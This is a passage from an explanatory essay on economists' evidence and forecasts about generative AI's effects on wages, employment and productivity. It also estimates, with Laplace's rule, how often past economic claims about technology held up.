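*Practice Makes Perfect* also points out a flaw in the Current Population Survey's wage data. To protect high earners' privacy, the survey used to record all pay above a fixed cap as the cap itself. In April 2023 it began to record the average pay of the people above the cap instead, so the highest recorded wages jumped. Many high earners are graduates in exposed occupations, so researchers who do not correct for the change could miss part of a fall in the premium.

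### Lower pay or fewer jobs?

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared occupations within industries. It found that wages were 4.9 percent lower in occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure than in those at the 10th, with no detectable difference in employment. The payroll study reached a different conclusion about how employers are adjusting, finding that young people's employment fell and pay hardly changed.

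The findings conflict most over starting pay. Azar and colleagues found that the same difference in exposure was associated with 10.8 percent lower starting wages in data from Revelio, a company that compiles online professional profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between exposure and young workers' starting pay.

ADP records what employers actually pay, so there is strong reason to trust its data on salaries. However, its pay figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI. A bank could cut its analysts' bonuses by a third and these data would not show it. Employers also rarely cut salaries, so they may reduce hiring first and let pay adjust later. The two studies may cover different employers, or one of them may be wrong.

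### Why Acemoglu expects little growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy vary widely. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. His method multiplies the cost savings on the tasks AI affects by those tasks' share of the economy. If AI reduces the cost of some tasks by 10 percent, and those tasks make up 5 percent of the economy, it saves the economy about 0.5 percent.

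Acemoglu used an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of work, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that work within ten years, a figure from a study of computer vision. Companies would therefore use AI in 4.6 percent of the economy. He averaged results from the writing and customer-support studies to estimate that AI would reduce labor costs for these tasks by 27 percent. Since labor is a little over half the cost of the tasks, their total cost would fall by 14.4 percent.

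The second column below uses his assumptions. The third is an invented example that shows how much the answer depends on them.

| | Acemoglu | More optimistic example |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| Part of it that is profitable within ten years | 23 percent | 50 percent |
| Cost saving on those tasks | 14.4 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6 percent |

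None of the changes in the third column is extreme, but together they make the gain nine times as large. Acemoglu chose his values when AI mainly answered questions and drafted text. He also left out the possibility that AI would speed up research, which some economists think could matter more than all the cost savings. His calculation is therefore weak evidence about what AI will do by 2034, though it is a reasonable estimate of what the technology of 2023 could do.

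Other economists using similar methods have got larger numbers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 0.25 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending mostly on how quickly companies adopt AI and how much work it can do.

A small gain in productivity would not protect workers' pay, since in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model workers lose most when a machine is only slightly cheaper than they are. Acemoglu expected AI to widen pay gaps less than earlier automation did, because the exposed tasks are spread more evenly across workers. But he found no evidence that AI would narrow those gaps, even if it made less-skilled people better at some tasks.

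### A survey of economists and AI specialists

Karger and colleagues' main contribution is a survey of expectations, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. They questioned 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), and 401 members of the public. Respondents took about eight hours on average. They gave numbers for specific years, so their forecasts can be checked against later data.

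The survey described three possible levels of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of all freelance software jobs that would take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. A system counted only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

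The median economist nevertheless expected little change in the economy. The table gives the median forecasts, both overall and under the rapid scenario.

| | Recent level | 2030 | 2030, rapid | 2050 | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, percent a year | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Adults working or looking for work, percent | 62.6 | 61.0 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households, percent | 71.2 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

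Much of the expected fall in participation comes from an aging population. To isolate AI's share, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which 59.2 percent of adults would be in the labor force in 2050. The difference is 4.2 points, or roughly 11 million of about 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million. The economists forecast only 6 percent unemployment in 2030 even with rapid progress, so they apparently expected many people who lost their jobs to stop looking for work.

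The survey covers wages less fully. The economists expected labor's share of income to fall but real median household income to keep growing, and to grow faster if AI progressed faster. With rapid progress, they expected white-collar work to stop growing as a share of the labor force, and expected care and service work to reach 57 percent of it by 2050. The forecasts do not establish what those care and service jobs would pay, which matters a great deal for inequality.

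The economists' reasons were mostly historical. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, many cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. Others expected shortages of power and chips, or thought that aging and trade wars would offset some of the gains.

Economists and AI specialists in the survey gave similar odds of moderate or rapid AI progress, which does not support the common assumption that economists are less worried because they expect less from the technology. Most of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy. In the rapid scenario, the AI specialists expected growth of 5.3 percent a year by 2050, while the economists expected 3.5 percent. Individual economists were also very unsure, with a typical range of 45.5 to 61 percent for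 labor force participation in 2050 under that scenario.

The researchers invited 4,866 experts and used the answers of 121. Only two of the economists were from the group they had classified as well known. Those who agreed to spend a day thinking about AI may not be typical. The forecasts also predate most of AI's advances in 2026.

### How economists' opinions changed during 2026

By the spring, most economists still saw little evidence of AI disrupting the job market but were "starting to take seriously the possibility" that it soon could, according to a news report quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026). Their main worry was that governments would not be ready.

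In June, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about AI's effect on the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

On July 13, more than 200 economists and AI researchers warned in a public statement that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years. They said this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They listed large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities, and called on economists, governments and technology companies to start preparing. The signatories include sixteen Nobel laureates, according to the organizers' announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

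Acemoglu signed the statement, although he had been the best-known skeptic about AI's economic benefits. Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu still finds much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless," but that recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption. This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, because his 2024 estimate assumed modest AI, while the statement is about what could happen if AI becomes much more capable. The statement also supports his long-held view that companies should build AI to assist workers instead of replacing them.

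The statement is good evidence that many leading economists now take large effects seriously, but it does little to show that those effects have begun. Its signatories give no probabilities and describe only what AI "may" and "could" do, so they could be right whether employment rises or falls. A month later, Brynjolfsson, one of its organizers, was still reporting no economy-wide job losses in his own payroll data.

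## What the cases have in common and what base rate they give

Most of the older claims can be checked against a decade of later data, but the claims about AI and wages are too new for that. How often the older claims held up gives a base rate, a starting estimate of how far to trust a new claim before looking at its own evidence. This rate depends heavily on what counts as holding up, and eight cases are too few to measure it, so the percentages are only illustrative.

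### Eight claims and how long they lasted

| Case | Claim | Date | First strong contrary evidence | Years between | What failed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate surplus | A degree will stay a poor investment for years | 1976 | Pay data for 1988 | 12 | Slow growth in demand for graduates | More graduates lower graduates' relative pay |
| Computers | Computer use explains a third to a half of the rise in the return to schooling | 1991 | The pencil study, 1997 | 6 | The reward for using a computer | Computers changed what people do at work |
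| Education race | Steadily rising demand and uneven supply explain the college wage premium | 1992 | Card and DiNardo, 2002 | 10 | The steady rise in demand | The effect of supply |
| Minor role for trade | Trade explains little of the rise in inequality | 1994 | The study of Chinese imports, 2013 | 19 | The assumption that displaced workers find other jobs | The small effect on pay gaps before 1995 |
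| Task boundary | Computers replace people only in rule-based tasks | 2003 | Google's self-driving cars, 2010 | 7 | The boundary | The account of computers before machine learning |
| Job polarization | Employment moves from middle-paid jobs to both ends | 2004 | Mishel and colleagues, 2013 | 9 | Lasting growth at the bottom, and the link to pay | The decline of middle-paid jobs |
| Job-loss forecasts | 47 percent of American jobs are at high risk | 2013 | The 9 percent estimate, 2016 | 3 | The figure, and the safety of creative work | The difficulty of automating dexterous work |
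| Automation and new tasks | Lost tasks explain 50 to 70 percent of differences in wage growth between groups | 2022 | None yet | – | Nothing yet | Everything so far |

Dating the contrary evidence takes some judgment. Freeman's critics objected within two years, but the clearest evidence against his forecast came in the 1980s, when young graduates' pay advantage passed its old peak. The task boundary lasted 7 years if we count Google's self-driving cars of 2010, but those were only prototypes. If we wait until 2018, when regulators let a machine detect an eye disease without a doctor, it lasted 15 years.

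The median time between a claim and strong evidence against it is nine years. Such evidence appeared within three years only for the 47 percent estimate. The oldest AI claims are about three years old, so the lack of strong evidence against most of them is little reason to believe them. Contrary evidence may arrive faster now that researchers can use payroll records a few months old, and the Danish study already challenges the claim about entry-level jobs.

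### Which parts held up

The next table scores the four kinds of claim separately. Forecasts include what a theory implied about later years, even if nobody made an explicit prediction.

| Case | Pattern | Cause | Magnitude | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate surplus | held | held | partly | failed |
| Computers | held | failed | failed | none made |
| Education race | held | held | held | failed |
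| Minor role for trade | held | held | held | failed |
| Task boundary | held | held | partly | failed |
| Job polarization | partly | partly | partly | failed |
| Job-loss forecasts | none made | partly | failed | too recent |
| Automation and new tasks | held | held so far | too recent | too recent |

Other people would score some of these cases differently. Adrian Wood, for example, would not accept that the claim of a minor role for trade held up. The education race explanation gets credit for the cause it proposed because the supply of educated workers clearly mattered, although nobody had measured the technology. The forecast that goes with the 47 percent figure runs to 2033.

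All five failed forecasts depended on something the economists had treated as fixed or steady. Freeman's forecast relied on demand for graduates continuing to grow slowly, and the race model relied on it continuing to grow fast. The trade economists did not expect imports from poor countries to grow as much as they did. Levy and Murnane thought someone would always have to write down the rules of a task before a machine could do it. Job polarization in the United States depended on a steady flow of people into low-paid services, and that flow stopped.

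Economists were sometimes too pessimistic and sometimes too optimistic. Freeman underestimated graduates' prospects, and the race model predicted a wider pay gap than the one that appeared. But economists were too optimistic about trade, and they overestimated how long it would be before machines could do non-routine work.

### Turning the scores into a rate

If one claim in eight held up completely, the obvious estimate for the next claim is 1/8, or 12.5 percent. But simple division works badly with so few cases. None of the five forecasts held up, and it would be rash to conclude that a sixth has no chance at all. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule in the eighteenth century that avoids this problem. After s successes in n cases, it puts the chance of success in the next case at

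(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely before we saw any cases.

The formula can be derived by picturing a red pin dropped at random along a ruler, with its position representing the unknown success rate. Eight white pins are then dropped at random, and each one that lands to the left of the red pin counts as a success. The nine pins divide the ruler into ten gaps. If we know only the order of the pins, the next white pin is equally likely to land in any of the ten. If one white pin is to the left of the red one, two of the ten gaps are on that side, so the chance that the next pin lands there is 2/10, or 20 percent.

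| What counts as a success | Successes | Cases scored | Estimated chance for the next claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No part has failed | 1 | 8 | 20 percent |
| The pattern held | 6 | 7 | 78 percent |
| The cause held | 5 | 8 | 60 percent |
| The magnitude held | 2 | 7 | 33 percent |
| The forecast held | 0 | 5 | 14 percent |

The same eight cases support both the conclusion that economists' theories usually fail and the conclusion that economists usually find a real mechanism. Whether to believe a theory depends on whether the reader needs only the cause, as a historian may, or the forecast, as a student choosing a degree does.

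The 20 percent estimate is generous because the only case in which nothing has failed, the automation model, is also the newest and has had little testing on later data. Without it, there are no successes in seven cases, and the estimate drops to 11 percent. The 14 percent estimate for forecasts may be too low, because it counts a forecast as a success only if both the direction and the rough size were right. Freeman correctly expected some recovery in the 1980s, and the race model correctly predicted that the premium would keep rising. If getting the direction right is enough, two of the five forecasts succeeded, and the estimate rises to 43 percent.

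All these figures are very uncertain. Under Laplace's assumptions, one success in eight leaves a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between 4 and 43 percent. Five successes in eight give a range of 35 to 83 percent.

### Problems with the count

Even those ranges are too narrow, because they treat the cases as independent. Most of the cases use the same American household surveys, and many involve the same people. David Autor co-wrote the task paper, an early paper on American polarization and the study of Chinese imports, and he ran the best test of the race model. Some evidence also counts against more than one theory. The slowdown in demand for graduates in the 1990s counts against both the education race and the computer explanation. Merging those two cases would raise the 20 percent estimate only to 22 percent, but the estimate would rest on less evidence.

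A more serious problem is how the cases got on the list. People tend to retell the story of a widely believed theory that had to be revised, but treat a modest claim that turned out to be true as background knowledge. Suppose economists made 28 claims about technology and wages, and 14 held up. If people still discuss half of the failures but only one of the successes, anyone looking back will find seven failures and one success, the same record as here, even though the true success rate was 50 percent.

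The count leaves out some successes. The 1966 automation commission correctly predicted that machines would not cause mass unemployment in the next decade. Adding the commission as a ninth case raises the estimate from 20 to 27 percent. But people also forget failures, such as Seymour Harris's 1949 warning about disappointed graduates and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecasts that got the graduate market backward. Selection probably makes the record look worse than it was, but nobody knows by how much.

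It is also unclear which past cases an AI claim should be compared with. Reference-class forecasting means predicting from the results of similar cases before considering what is special about the new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended it in the 1970s. Planners now use it to estimate what railways and bridges will cost, by looking at how far earlier projects went over budget instead of trusting the new project's own plan.

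Railways are fairly easy to group together, but the study of entry-level jobs belongs both with economists' claims about technology and with studies that compare exposed groups of workers with less exposed ones. The study of Chinese imports is in the second group, and its local findings still held when the economists extended it to 2019. A base rate built from such studies might be much higher, but it would be less useful for judging a forecast about the whole economy, because critics of the import study mainly questioned the step from local to national effects.

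### Revision as progress

Many economists would object to counting a revised theory as a failure. Autor thinks each new paradigm improved on the last. Physics and medicine also advance by correcting earlier theories, and a field that never revised its theories would be more worrying.

This is a good defense of economics, but it doesn't help someone who has to act on the current version of a theory. A student who chose a career in 2004 because computers could not do the work gained nothing from a better theory in 2022. Revision also counts as progress only if the new version explains new data better, and the automation model has not had enough time for a real test.

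Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* gives a different reason for not scoring economists' projections as forecasts. Chandar, one of the economists behind the payroll study, was among the five on the Wall Street Journal's panel who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The question gave no date, and Chandar had about 50 years in mind. Chandar also expected the reduction to come from AI making people rich enough to work less, which is less alarming than the answer might suggest.

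According to Chandar, most economists make such projections with a simple model that holds everything else equal to show how one force works. They know that wars, new laws and other inventions will also affect the result. Chandar would hesitate to bet much money on the projection and says that it "isn't really a prediction." If economists mean their projections this way, a wrong number does not prove that the model was wrong, because one of those other forces may have changed the result.

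This excuse works better for some cases than for others. It would be unfair to blame a model of graduates' pay for not predicting a pandemic. But the race model failed after 1992 even though Autor used the actual number of graduates. Demand had changed, and the model was supposed to describe demand. Headlines also rarely include the words "all else equal". If a projection is only a teaching device, people should not use it to reassure or frighten workers.

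### How experts do in other fields

The low score for forecasts is more convincing because experts elsewhere have also predicted poorly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing political experts in the 1980s by asking them for probabilities and checking what happened. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that events experts were 90 percent confident about happened only about 70 percent of the time. He added that people tend to expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. The bank teller's job fits this pattern, since it survived the cash machine for decades and then began to disappear.

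Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that experts barely beat a rule that gave each of three outcomes the same chance, but did far better than undergraduates. People often cite Tetlock's work as proof that experts are useless, but these results don't support that. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later scored some forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). Specialists beat other forecasters at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. Tetlock and colleagues also note that the experts in the original project had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past rates when they forecast economic indicators. The long-range study was small, and neither project tested forecasts of wage gaps.

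In a more recent test, which included AI, 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered questions in 2022 about technology and global risks. By 2025, the organizers could score 38 of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. They expected too little progress in AI. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the subject experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. The same people expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not simply cautious about technology.

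Low statistical power in published economics helps explain the low score for magnitudes. Power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. In *The Power of Bias in Economics Research*, Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos (2017) examined about 64,000 estimates from 159 areas of research and found that the median power across areas was 18 percent or less.

Low statistical power makes published effects look too big. Suppose a program raises wages by 1 percent, but the typical study is so imprecise that only an estimate of about 2 percent or more is statistically significant. About one study in six will get such an estimate by luck. If journals publish only those studies, then even without any cheating, every published estimate will be at least about double the true effect.

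Ioannidis and his coauthors measured exaggeration by comparing the average estimate in each area with the average from the studies with the most statistical power. Nearly 80 percent of the averages were too large, typically by a factor of two, and about a third by a factor of four or more. In one example from their 2015 draft, the average of 1,474 estimates implies that raising the American minimum wage by 10 percent cuts employment by 1.9 percent, while the 60 estimates with adequate power imply a cut of only about 0.1 percent. The researchers advise readers to reduce a typical result from a single study by half or more.

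Two large projects published in April 2026 reached results that seem to conflict about how reliable the research is. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested published findings on data that the original researchers had not used. Of 24 economics papers, 42.5 percent held up, and the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.28 to 0.13. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reanalyzed the original data of 110 articles. When they varied the methods, 72 percent of significant results stayed significant and the median effect hardly changed.

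Both can be right, because results hold up more easily under new methods than on new data. The race model, for example, failed on new data. A result can also hold up on new data even if its explanation is wrong, as Krueger's computer premium did in Germany.

### Does AI belong with the earlier cases?

The argument for comparing AI with earlier technologies rests mostly on how slowly companies adopt new tools. Forked Lightning cites Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's study of 166 countries over two centuries, which found that countries adopted new technologies an average of about 45 years after their invention. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, many economists gave historical base rates as a reason for forecasting growth close to its recent trend.

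The counterargument is that machines that learn from examples might take over new work as soon as it appears. Comin and Hobijn also found that adoption has become faster over time, and software spreads without anyone rebuilding a factory.

The rates in the table measure how often economists' claims held up, so economists could be wrong about AI as often as before even if it is unlike any earlier invention. If AI is unprecedented, past data are a worse guide, and forecasts should fail more often. That would be a reason to trust both alarming and reassuring forecasts less.

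Better research could raise the success rate. Some of the AI studies followed the same workers over time or assigned the technology at random, which Krueger could not do. These methods should help most with identifying causes, but they help less with estimating the size of effects, because AI keeps changing. Even a correct estimate of how a 2023 chatbot affected pay may be a poor guide to the effects of systems that work for hours without help.

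The old rates therefore seem a reasonable starting point for AI, perhaps a little low for causes and a little high for forecasts.

### Applying the rates to the AI claims

Each of the four main AI claims combines several kinds of claim, so no single discount fits it.

| AI claim | Kind | Starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps weaker workers catch up on some tasks | Cause | 60 percent |
| AI will narrow pay gaps | Forecast | 14 percent |
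| Young people's employment has fallen behind in exposed occupations | Pattern | 78 percent |
| AI is the reason | Cause | 60 percent |
| The shortfall is 19 percent | Magnitude | 33 percent |
| The college wage premium has fallen since 2022 | Pattern | 78 percent |
| AI exposure accounts for 28 percent of the fall | Magnitude | 33 percent |
| AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth | Forecast | 14 percent |

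The finding that AI helps weaker workers most deserves a probability above 60 percent for the tasks that researchers tested, because part of the evidence comes from a randomized experiment, and none of the eight older claims rested on one. But the finding is about output. The conclusion that pay gaps will narrow is a forecast, and its probability should start from a rate near the bottom of the table.

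For entry-level jobs, we can use odds to combine the starting rate with specific evidence. A 60 percent chance that AI is the cause means odds of 3 to 2. The Danish result was that employers' encouragement of chatbots made no difference. Suppose we think this result is half as likely if AI is the cause as if it is not. The odds then fall to 3 to 4, a chance of 43 percent. The American finding was that the decline was concentrated where AI does the work itself. If we think this finding is twice as likely if AI is the cause, the odds return to 3 to 2, or 60 percent. People will disagree about these numbers, but writing them down shows where they disagree.

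The 19 percent figure needs a larger reduction. Halving it, as Ioannidis and his coauthors suggest for a typical single result, gives a shortfall of about 10 percent, which would still be bad news for people leaving school. The payroll study covers millions of workers, so its main weakness is that its employers may not represent the country.

The discount matters less than one might expect for the college wage premium. AI explains 14 percent of the fall in the premium if the true effect is half the estimate, and 56 percent if it is twice the estimate. Even in the second case, almost half of the fall has other causes.

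Acemoglu's forecast of a tiny gain in productivity is the most reassuring of the four claims, but it gets one of the lowest starting rates because it is entirely a forecast. It could also be too high, because the experiments behind it may have exaggerated the cost savings, or too low, because AI has improved enormously since 2023. A looser forecast, such as a gain of less than half a percentage point a year, would be more likely to be right but less reassuring.

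Alarming forecasts start with an equally low probability. Karger and colleagues mention a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. His forecast is specific and has a short deadline, and similar warnings since the 1960s have mostly failed. But a low probability for Amodei's figure does not make it likely that nothing will change, because unemployment could rise to 7 percent, or stay at 4 percent while pay falls.

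Low statistical power also weakens reassuring studies. For example, the household survey that showed no jump in graduate unemployment could easily have missed a rise limited to a few majors.

The broadest reassurance is that technology has always created new work. Autor relied on this in 2022 when he wrote that he did not foresee a time when labor would stop being scarce. Suppose we count steam power, electricity, the assembly line, the computer and the internet as five chances for machines to make human labor permanently unnecessary. None of them did, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/7, or 14 percent, that the sixth will.
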